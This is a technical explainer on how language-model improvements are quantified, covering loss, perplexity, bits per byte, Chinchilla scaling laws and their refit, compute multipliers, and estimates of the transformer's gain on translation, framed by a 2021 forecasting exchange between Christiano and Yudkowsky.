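# What a "4x" or "10x" improvement in a language model means: loss, compute multipliers and task performance

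## The 2021 prediction and the terms needed to read it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, one piece at a time, and can write by choosing likely continuations. When researchers find a better way to build or train one, they often state the gain as a single factor, such as "4x" or "10x". The factor can refer to how well the model predicts text, how much computation the method saves in training, the size of the model, or its success on tasks such as answering questions. These factors can differ by orders of magnitude for the same method, so a forecast about "4x" gains is ambiguous until someone specifies the measure. One such forecast was made in September 2021, and a 10x gain was claimed within eleven weeks.

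The forecast came up in an argument about how suddenly AI will become powerful. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended a "soft takeoff", in which developers keep scaling up roughly the technology they already have and its effects grow gradually over decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a "hard takeoff", in which someone unexpectedly discovers how to build general intelligence and the resulting systems very quickly become able to save or destroy the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the chat logs and dates this conversation to 22–24 September 2021. The two were looking for something in the next few years on which their predictions differed, and big jumps from single ideas fit Yudkowsky's view better than Christiano's.

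Christiano offered a candidate, writing that the size of jump that would surprise him was shrinking and that in a few years even a "factor of 4 jump from some clever innovation" would be very surprising. On 24 September Yudkowsky asked him to say more about the factor. Christiano answered that he would be surprised "if a clever innovation does more good than spending 4x more compute" (computation). Yudkowsky replied that, as it stood, this sounded like a bet he was extremely likely to win. Christiano first thought that the transformer, the network design on which most large language models rest, would probably not have won Yudkowsky the bet when it was introduced in 2017. He then checked the translation results in the original paper and found that they easily exceeded the 4x threshold. He still did not expect further improvements of that size, but Yudkowsky did.

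Christiano then defined an innovation as an idea that took little work to find compared with the work people had already put into the problem. The savings he had in mind were in the compute used to train a model, and he wanted new methods compared with rivals of the same date. Yudkowsky had remarked that papers claim tenfold savings all the time, though typically against the best method of two years earlier. Christiano also agreed that "10x" on machine translation would mean that the old method needs ten times the compute to match the new one's result. He added that he would be even more surprised if a new method reached the old result with a tenth of the compute. The two tests differ because a method that helps only at large scale can pass the first and fail the second.

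The word "good" remained loosely defined. Using four times the compute improves a model on almost any measure, but a clever idea can improve it more than that on one measure and less on another. When Yudkowsky asked how to judge a messy case, Christiano suggested human evaluations or the log-probability that the model assigns to text, which measure different things. He expected the key ambiguity to be over what counts as an established measurement.

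On 8 December 2021, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced three papers on language models from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One of them, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), mentioned a model that looks up relevant passages while it predicts text. That model had matched the language modelling of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, with "over a 10× reduction in training compute". Readers asked whether this already cast doubt on the prediction. Christiano, who had been speaking of a time some years off, answered that a gain in predicting text would carry over only partly to other tasks. But the units kept changing during the discussion. One commenter had been using model size, while Christiano also used dollars per doubling of "model quality". The commenter ended by asking what an "x factor quality improvement" meant. Answering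 that requires some definitions.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. Rae and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,000. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large and varied collection of text for training and testing, reports an average of 0.29335 tokens per byte for the tokenizer of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. A byte stores one plain English letter or space, so a token covers about 3.4 characters of such text on average.

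A tokenizer might split the sentence "The cat sat" into three tokens, with each space attached to the word after it. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Suppose it assigns the following probabilities to the tokens that actually come next.

| Token | Bytes | Probability | Cost in nats (−ln p) | Cost in bits (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
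| "The" | 3 | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| " cat" | 4 | 1/32 | 3.47 | 5 |
| " sat" | 4 | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Whole sentence | 11 | 1/1,024 | 6.93 | 10 |

The probabilities multiply to give the probability of the sentence, and the logarithms add. The loss is the average cost per token:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. Here L = 6.93 / 3 = 2.31 nats, a nat being the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits and gives 3.33 bits per token. Lower is better. A model that was certain of every token, and right, would have a loss of zero, and one that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4 nats.

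Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token. In the example it is e^2.31, or 10.1, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Perplexity carries the same information as the loss, but the two do not change by the same factor. Dividing the perplexity by four, from 10.1 to 2.5, lowers the loss from 2.31 to 0.92 nats, a factor of 2.5. Dividing the loss by four lowers the perplexity to 1.8, a factor of 5.7. A "4x" improvement in text prediction can therefore describe two different models, depending on which measure is used.

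The choice of tokenizer does more damage. Imagine a second model that reads single bytes, so that the same sentence is eleven tokens long, and let it also give the whole sentence a probability of 1/1,024. It predicts the sentence exactly as well as the first model. Yet its loss per token is 6.93 / 11 = 0.63 nats, which looks 3.7 times better. The usual remedy is bits per byte, the total cost in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes:

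bits per byte = (T / B) · L / ln 2

where B is the number of bytes. Both models come to 10 / 11, or 0.91. *The Pile* recommends this measure over perplexity because it does not vary with the tokenizer, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to compare tokenizers today. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) offers a word-level perplexity as a more readable alternative. It spreads the total cost over the words in the text, and it gives both of the imaginary models 10.1.

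A model's loss in bits per byte is also the average number of bits an ideal compressor using that model would need to store each byte of text. Rae and colleagues trace this link between the statistical modelling of language and compression to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. "The cat sat" takes up 88 bits as plain bytes, and an ideal compressor using the example model would store it in about 10.

### Parameters, training compute and the floor under the loss

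Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights and two offsets, so eight parameters; GPT-3 has 175 billion. Researchers often use the parameter count to measure a model's size, and compare two models that reach the same result by the ratio of their counts. For the model behind the 10x claim, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) gives a ratio of 25 against GPT-3 and about 10 against the paper's own models without retrieval.

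Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation counts two operations, one multiplication and one addition, per parameter for each token in the forward pass, when the model processes the text. *SpaceByte* (2024) explains that training takes three times as many operations as the forward pass alone, because it also includes a backward pass that computes how to adjust the parameters. The total is six operations per parameter per token. A toy model with 1,000 parameters trained on a million tokens needs 6 billion FLOP. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, needs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

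Training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the size of the model. A model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the training tokens takes the same compute to train. If it performs as well as the larger model, the improvement is 4x in parameters but zero in training compute, though the smaller model will take less compute to run.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss falls as a power law in model size, amount of data and training compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Such formulas are called scaling laws. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) quotes the paper's exponent for parameters as about 0.076, so the loss of a model with N parameters is proportional to N^−0.076 as long as data is not the bottleneck. Four times the parameters then multiply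 the loss by 4^−0.076, or 0.90, and ten times the parameters multiply it by 0.84. Dividing the loss by four through size alone would require a model about 80 million times larger.

That last figure is unsuitable as a plan because it runs far past any existing model, and because the simple power law lets the loss fall towards zero, which cannot happen with real text. Many continuations can follow "The cat", and a reader who has seen only those two words cannot know which one the writer chose. Later scaling laws therefore add a constant, called the irreducible loss. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes the three parts of a widely used version: the loss of an ideal model, which is this constant and should equal the entropy (the built-in unpredictability) of the text; an error from having only N parameters; and an error from training for a limited number of steps on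 a limited sample. The two errors together make up the reducible loss, the only part that better methods or more compute can remove.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats, of which 1.7 is the fitted irreducible loss and 0.3 is reducible. A method that cuts the reducible loss by a factor of four brings it to 0.075 and the total loss to 1.775, a fall of 11%. "4x" sounds more impressive than "11%", but both correctly describe the same change.

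The factor also depends on the irreducible loss, which is estimated by fitting a curve and can't be observed directly. Errors in that estimate matter more as a model's loss gets closer to it. Suppose a new method lowers the total loss from 2.0 to 1.85. If the fitted irreducible loss is 1.7, the reducible loss falls from 0.3 to 0.15, a 2x improvement. If the fit gives 1.8 instead, the reducible loss falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the same experiment counts as a 4x improvement.

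### Downstream tasks and task scores

Most people want a language model to answer questions, check facts or write code, not to have a low loss. Researchers call these uses downstream tasks because they come after the next-token prediction that the model was first trained on. Rae and colleagues point out that the training objective only approximates these goals, since the model learns to predict everything in a text but the user cares about only some of it.

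The task score is the model's result on a downstream task, usually the percentage of items it gets right, so 14 correct answers out of 20 is a score of 70%. Rae and colleagues tested their models on 152 tasks. They measured the 20 language modelling tasks in bits per byte. The other tasks were multiple choice, and they counted the answer the model gave the highest probability as its choice.

That last step discards information. If the right answer already ranked first and its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.80, the model's prediction improves but the score stays the same. A much smaller rise, from 0.30 to 0.34, changes the item from wrong to right if the strongest wrong answer falls from 0.35 to 0.33.

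Scores also have a ceiling, which limits how far they can be multiplied. A model can improve 4x by going from 20% to 80%, but a 4x improvement on 30% would exceed 100%. People then tend to count errors instead. Going from 80% to 95% is also a 4x improvement by that measure, because the error rate falls from 20% to 5%.

Just before Rae and colleagues report the 10x reduction, they cite GLaM, another efficient model, which beat GPT-3 across 29 language tasks and took a third of the compute to train. These two figures do not rank the methods, because GLaM's 3x saving came with better results on tasks, while the 10x reduction is for equal performance at language modelling. A reader who sees 3x and then 10x will probably still conclude that retrieval was the larger advance.

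### What "4x better" can mean

Someone who claims that a new method is four times better than an old one may be making any of these claims:

- Loss: with the same training compute, the new method's loss is a quarter of the old one's. Hardly anyone who says "4x" can mean this, since the irreducible loss usually rules it out.
- Reducible loss: the distance between the loss and its fitted floor is a quarter of what it was. The claim needs a value for the floor.
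- Compute: the old method would need four times the training compute to match the new one. This factor is the compute multiplier, and it is the reading closest to Christiano's wording in 2021. It stays incomplete until the speaker names the result to be matched, whether a loss or a task score, and the scale at which the comparison takes place.
- Parameters: the old method would need a model four times as large to reach the same result, whatever either model cost to train.
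- Task score: the new method gets four times as many items right, or a quarter as many wrong, on a named set of tasks.

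## Converting a fall in loss into a compute multiplier

Researchers usually report a new method's loss, while Christiano's "4x" referred to compute. Getting from one to the other takes a formula for how the loss falls as compute grows, and the standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted this formula to the final losses:

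L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token.

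Gopher, the largest model that Rae and colleagues described in December 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99. More than four-fifths of its reducible loss came from a shortage of text, so a larger model trained on the same text would hardly have done better. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla predicted every part of the Pile better than Gopher did. On the portion drawn from general web pages, its loss was 0.667 bits per byte against Gopher's 0.691, a fall of 3.5%. Some of that fall may come from smaller changes made at the same time, such as a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts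 the parameters).

### Splitting the compute between parameters and text

In symbols, the rule of six operations per parameter per token is C ≈ 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this shortcut against a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found differences of at most 10%. With C fixed, a larger model must make do with less text. Putting D = C/(6N) into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

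L = E + A/N^α + B · (6N/C)^β

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At the best split, then, the two penalties stand in a fixed ratio, and neither can become negligible while the other stays large. Solving for N and D gives

N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the same algebra and highlights the case where α and β are nearly equal, as they are in practice. Both exponents on C are then close to one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter barely changes with scale. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text, which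 helps explain why Gopher was trained on so little text for its size.

The last step is to put the best N and D back into the two penalties. A/N^α becomes proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and so does B/D^β. The whole reducible loss therefore falls as a single power of compute:

L(C) = E + K · C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

where K collects the remaining constants. The published exponents give γ = (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62 = 0.154. This is smaller than either exponent alone because the compute has to pay for both parameters and text.

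### Which constants to use

The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce them. They recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure by reading off the position and colour of each dot, which gave losses accurate to about 0.01. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got noticeably different constants, and they eventually traced the difference to two mistakes.

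One problem was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens. The other was in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them and so stopped before finding the best fit. Hoffmann's team confirmed this second mistake, which also explained a suspiciously narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that sets the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

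| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| γ = αβ/(α+β) | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Best model size for Gopher's compute | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |

The bottom row, which uses the formula for N above with a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, is a useful check. The unrounded constants give 40 billion parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues reported for this method. But their two other methods of finding the best size, which didn't use the formula, led them to build Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, and only the refit agrees with that choice.

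A third fit gives a similar result. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used data points from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4, a different collection of web text, and forced α and β to be equal. Both came out at 0.353, with E at 1.87, which makes γ 0.176. The refit is probably the better guide to the original experiments.

The exponent varies between studies, so 0.178 is not a universal constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 for its own, much smaller models, and cites another group's values of 0.092 to 0.106. It notes that Hoffmann and colleagues used a different tokenizer and different text. The irreducible loss also depends on both, because it is measured per token on a particular kind of text. E = 1.69 therefore can't be assumed to hold for a model with another tokenizer.

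### What four times the compute buys

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, close to what both the published constants and the refit give for Gopher, and its developer splits any further compute optimally between model size and training data. With the published constants, 0.31 of that loss is reducible. Four times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 4^(−0.154), or 0.81, and the total loss falls to 1.94. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 0.70.

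| Starting from a loss of 2.0 | Published constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Total loss after 4x compute | 1.94 (3.0% lower) | 1.96 (2.0% lower) |
| Total loss after 10x compute | 1.91 (4.6% lower) | 1.94 (3.1% lower) |
| Compute needed to divide the reducible loss by 4 | 8,300x | 2,400x |

The last row comes from solving x^(−γ) = 1/4, which gives x = 4^(1/γ). This value is very sensitive to γ. At the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, x would be about 3 million. The refit has the steeper of the two curves in the table, so cutting the reducible loss by a given fraction takes less compute under the refit. But extra compute lowers the total loss by less, because the refit's higher irreducible loss leaves less to remove.

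The 8,300x is also a long extrapolation. The published curve reaches a loss of 2.0 at about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so 8,300 times as much is close to 10²⁷. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments with fixed budgets stopped at 3 × 10²¹. They noticed that the curve of lowest loss bends slightly even on logarithmic axes, so small and large models lead to different projections. They left this bend out of the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that when the formula was used to predict the loss of larger runs from smaller ones, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. This matters much less for a factor of four or ten, provided that the measured runs used a similar amount of compute.

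### The multiplier as a horizontal distance

Imagine a graph with compute along the bottom, on a logarithmic scale, and loss up the side. Each method is a curve that slopes gently down to the right. The vertical gap between two curves is the difference in loss at equal compute. The horizontal gap is the difference in compute at equal loss, and on a logarithmic scale that distance is a ratio, the compute multiplier. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, define it this way. They turn each fitted curve around, so that it gives the compute needed for a loss ℓ, and divide:

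multiplier at loss ℓ = C_old(ℓ) / C_new(ℓ)

Because the curves are so shallow, a small vertical gap corresponds to a wide horizontal one. Suppose that a new method lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.94 with no extra compute. To match it, the old method's compute has to grow by

((2.00 − E) / (1.94 − E))^(1/γ)

With the published constants, the multiplier is (0.31/0.25)^6.5, or 4.1x. With the refit, it is (0.183/0.123)^5.6, or 9.3x. The same 3% fall in loss is a "4x" improvement or nearly a "10x" improvement, depending on which fit of the same experiments one uses. Within the refit, moving E up or down by its standard error of 0.03, with the other constants fixed, gives multipliers from 6x to 16x. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since a fit with a higher E also tends to have a steeper curve, which partly cancels the effect. Still, anyone who quotes a compute multiplier derived from a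 loss should say which curve they used.

We can directly calculate the compute multiplier for the shift from Gopher's proportions to Chinchilla's. Gopher used about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-operations rule. With the published constants, a model with the best split reaches Gopher's predicted loss with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the better split is worth 3.9x. With the refit, it is worth 2.0x. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated that moving from Kaplan and colleagues' recommendations to Hoffmann's was worth 2x to 4x, depending on model size. Hoffmann and colleagues published their result six months after Christiano named a factor of four as his threshold for surprise. The improvement was just below that threshold with the published constants and half of it with the refit.

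### When the multiplier stays the same at every scale

A method can have the same compute multiplier at every loss. Suppose it makes each parameter as effective as m parameters were under the old method, and each token as effective as n tokens were. Its loss is then given by the old formula with mN in place of N and nD in place of D. Because compute is proportional to ND, the new method reaches with compute C exactly the loss that the old one reaches with mn × C, so its multiplier is mn. On a plot of loss against the logarithm of compute, the whole curve shifts left by the same distance.

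Ho and colleagues build their measure of progress on this idea. They call mN the effective parameters and nD the effective data, assume that better methods make both m and n grow exponentially, and calculate effective compute from the product of effective parameters and effective data. The growth rates add, so if better methods double the effective parameters every 24 months and the effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months (1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8). Most versions of their model leave out the irreducible loss because their data, from some 200 papers, were too noisy to estimate it. They report that including it made no practical difference to their doubling times.

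A method that changes α or β changes the slope of the curve. The horizontal distance between the old and new curves then depends on where one measures it, so no fixed m and n can describe the method.

### Two directions

Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.10) with the old method and as C^(−0.15) with the new one, both methods have the same irreducible loss, and the two curves meet at compute C₀. At a budget of 100 C₀, the reducible loss is 100^(−0.10), or 63%, of its value at C₀ with the old method and 100^(−0.15), or 50%, with the new one.

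To reach 63%, the new method needs a budget x with (x/C₀)^(−0.15) = 100^(−0.10), so x = 100^(2/3) · C₀ = 21.5 C₀. The old method needs 100 C₀, or 4.6x as much. To reach 50%, the old method needs a budget y with (y/C₀)^(−0.10) = 100^(−0.15), so y = 100^1.5 · C₀ = 1,000 C₀. That is 10x the 100 C₀ that the new method needs. Both multipliers are correct, and they describe the same two methods at the same budget of 100 C₀.

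| Budget for both methods | Saving: the new method reaches the old result with | Catching up: the old method matches the new result with |
|---|---|---|
| C₀ | the same compute | the same compute |
| 10 C₀ | 2.2x less | 3.2x more |
| 100 C₀ | 4.6x less | 10x more |
| 1,000 C₀ | 10x less | 32x more |
| 10,000 C₀ | 22x less | 100x more |

If the old exponent is p and the new, larger exponent is q, the saving at a budget of C is (C/C₀)^(1−p/q) and the factor for catching up is (C/C₀)^(q/p−1). Above C₀, both grow with the budget, and the factor for catching up is always larger. In this example, it passes four at 16 C₀, while the saving passes four at 64 C₀. Between those budgets, whether the improvement counts as "4x" depends on which measure is used.

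The two 10x entries in the table describe the same horizontal line on the graph, which connects the new method at 100 C₀ to the old method at 1,000 C₀, where their losses are equal. At a budget of 100 C₀, 10x is the compute multiplier the old method needs to catch up with the new one. At a budget of 1,000 C₀, it is the saving from using the new method instead of the old one. Chen and colleagues avoid ambiguity about the budget by labelling each multiplier with either its loss or the old method's compute. Gundlach and colleagues also treat the multiplier as a function of the old method's compute rather than a single number.

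Below C₀, the new method is worse than the old one. At a hundredth of C₀, it needs 4.6 times as much compute to get the same result, so a laboratory that tried it only at that scale would drop it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such methods exist but nobody has found them because the tests were too small.

The gap between 0.10 and 0.15 is wide to keep the arithmetic simple, and real gaps tend to be narrower. Chen and colleagues project that the multiplier for one recent change to the transformer rises from 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 2.7 at 10²⁵, much more slowly than in the table. Several papers on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, also describe an advantage over ordinary models that grows with the compute budget. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) calls the ratio an "efficiency lever", while *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) and *Every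 Activation Boosted* (2025) call it "efficiency leverage". The latter two model it as a power of compute, which is also the form that two curves with different slopes produce.

### What the 2021 exchange made of this

Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that it is more impressive for a new technique to match the old one's results with a tenth of the compute than for the old one to need ten times as much compute to catch up. He thought that techniques saturate, so at some point more training stops helping until there is a new technique. Christiano replied that people who scale far past the previous record can usually find the tricks needed to keep the old approach working.

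If a technique does saturate, the factor by which its compute must grow to catch up has no upper limit. For example, under the scaling law with the published constants, a model with one billion parameters has a size penalty of 0.35, so its loss can never fall below 2.04, however much text it trains on. Gopher's predicted loss is 1.99, so no amount of compute would let the smaller model match it, even though Gopher's compute saving is finite at any loss the smaller model can reach.

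Yudkowsky worried that, in practice, nobody would spend ten times the cost of a large model just to settle a bet. Christiano expected that they would know roughly how much a tenfold increase in scale improves performance, and roughly how far a new method had beaten its rivals, and could compare the two. This is the conversion done above with 2.00 and 1.94. It needs only the old method's curve, but it always measures how much more compute the old method would need to catch up. To find how much compute the new method saves, someone has to train it at smaller budgets as well.

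### Parameters and compute

Since the amount of text can change along with the size of the model, quadrupling the parameters can mean any of the following for training compute:

- No change, if the developer cuts the text to a quarter. Chinchilla and Gopher differ in roughly this way.
- 4x, if the amount of text stays the same.
- About 15x with the refit, or 22x with the published constants, if the developer also adds text to keep the best split. The size of the best model grows only as about the square root of compute, so four times the size takes roughly 4² times the compute.

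The link is even looser when a network does not use each parameter exactly once per token. Chen and colleagues study looped transformers, which send each token through the same block of layers several times. They compare a model that runs one block twice with a model that runs two separate blocks once each. Both do the same number of operations, but the first stores fewer parameters. A mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, stores many more parameters than it uses on any one token. For both kinds of model, C ≈ 6ND holds only if N counts the parameters used on each token, with a parameter counted again each time it is reused.

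### Training compute and inference compute

Running a finished model, called inference, requires only the forward pass, so the compute per token depends only on the number of parameters, N. Chinchilla took about as much compute to train as Gopher and a quarter as much to run. In 2021 Christiano said that a tenfold saving in compute would be harder to achieve in inference than in training.

The best split derived above does not account for inference. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text, because it will be cheaper to run.

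According to the refit, a model half the best size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as much text, which raises the training compute by 26%. A model a quarter of the best size needs 18 times as much text and 4.5 times the training compute. A model smaller than about a seventh of the best size can't reach that loss with any amount of text, because its size penalty alone exceeds the reducible loss of the best-sized model.

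Halving a model's size is worthwhile if the model will be heavily used. The compute saved in use exceeds the extra training compute once the smaller model has processed about 1.6 times as many tokens in use as the larger model would have seen in training. But the smaller model looks worse when only training compute is counted, with a multiplier of 0.8.

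## How large a gain was the transformer?

Christiano and Yudkowsky first applied the factor of four to the transformer. Others have since estimated the transformer's gain from translation scores, published losses and new experiments, and their estimates range from no gain to more than 300x. Most of the spread comes from which systems they compared and at what scale.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a translation system. Many of its rivals were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time and carry a running summary from each step to the next. The most common kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory). A transformer lets every position look at the others directly. For each token it computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. It compares the query with every key, turns the matches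 into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) · V

Here d_k is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns the matches into weights. For a sentence of n tokens, each represented by d numbers, attention takes a number of operations proportional to n²·d, compared with n·d² for a recurrent layer. The smaller of the two original transformers had d = 512, and few sentences are that long, so attention usually needed fewer operations. It also handles all positions at once, which shortens training on parallel chips without changing the number of operations.

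### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues measured quality in BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), the standard translation score, which *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) also uses to compare hardware. BLEU measures how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one:

BLEU = 100 · b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also occur in the human translation, p₂ is the same share for pairs of adjacent words, and so on up to runs of four. The factor b drops below one if the machine's text is too short. Suppose the human wrote "the cat sat on a mat" and the machine wrote "the cat sat on the mat". Five of the six words match, because the human used "the" only once, along with three of the five pairs, two of the four triples and one of the three runs of four. The product is 1/12 and its fourth root is 0.54, so the score is 54. One harmless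 change cost 46 points, though in practice researchers pool the counts over a whole test set.

BLEU also depends on how the scorer splits text into words. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports 43.2 for a transformer on English–French with one way of splitting and 41.4 with another. This 1.8-point difference is larger than the 1.2-point gain of Vaswani and colleagues' bigger model over the best earlier single model on the same language pair.

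These are the main results from the 2017 paper, with training compute in FLOP. GNMT is a recurrent network, and ConvS2S is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in fixed windows. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models that translate together.

| System | English–German BLEU | Compute | English–French BLEU | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
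| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Big transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

From these figures, Christiano put the gain at about 100x for German and 10x for French. He didn't show his working, but comparing only the powers of ten would give both numbers. For German, the figure is on the order of 10²⁰ for the GNMT ensemble and 10¹⁸ for the small transformer. For French, it is on the order of 10²⁰ for the earlier single models and 10¹⁹ for the big transformer. The full figures give 55x for German and 5x to 7x for French. *An In-depth Walkthrough on Evolution of Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also describes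 the paper's compute figures as 10 to 100 times better than those of earlier models.

Christiano still found such a large gain surprising, and Yudkowsky suggested having someone check it, since surprising claims in papers are wrong more often than other claims. A reader re-analyzed the table and posted the results under the transcript. The speedup ranged from none to over 300x depending on the calculation, and the reader concluded that the paper did not support the 10x to 100x claim well.

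### Four choices that move the number

The estimated gain depends most on whether the transformer is compared with ensembles or single models. An ensemble of ConvS2S models used eight times the compute of a single model and scored only 1.2 points higher on German, so comparing the transformer with ensembles means comparing it with a wasteful use of compute. The reader found that the gain was about ten times smaller when the comparison used single models, but also wondered why ensembles were popular before transformers and not afterwards. If combining several older models worked better than enlarging one, ensembles were the fair baseline, and the larger estimates deserve more weight.

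Dividing the score by the compute gives strange results, because scores differ by a few percent and compute by large factors, so the system that used the least compute nearly always ranks first. By this measure the small transformer is over six times "better" than the big one, although the big one translates better in both languages. The reader put the small transformer at about 6x to 40x over earlier single models and the big one at about 1x to 6x. The "no speedup" result comes from comparing the big transformer with the mixture of experts on German, where the transformer used slightly more compute and scored 2.4 points higher. On French, the small transformer comes out more than 300 times better than the ensembles, even though it translated worse than every earlier system in the table.

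To allow for diminishing returns, the reader also estimated how many points each method gained per unit of extra compute. On German, going from one GNMT to an ensemble added 1.7 points for 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while going from the small to the big transformer added 1.1 points for 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about five times as much per operation. The same calculation for French gives about 145x, and the reader's range was 100x to 300x. The French figure is so high largely because the small transformer did poorly on French and had a lot of room to improve. The reader also pointed out that the method compares unlike things, since the transformer was made larger while GNMT was improved by adding copies.

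The language pair matters because the French training set had 36 million sentence pairs and the German one 4.5 million. Earlier single models took 6 to 16 times as much compute to train on French as on German. The transformer used the same amount for both, so its reduction in compute looks larger on French if its score is comparable to theirs.

A simpler comparison doesn't divide scores. If a transformer scored higher than an older system and used less compute, the ratio of the two compute budgets is a minimum for the compute multiplier, whether the multiplier is measured at the transformer's score or the older system's. The small transformer meets both conditions against every earlier system on German, and the big transformer does on French.

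| Compared with | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | at least 6x | at least 5x |
| Best earlier ensemble | at least 23x | at least 52x |

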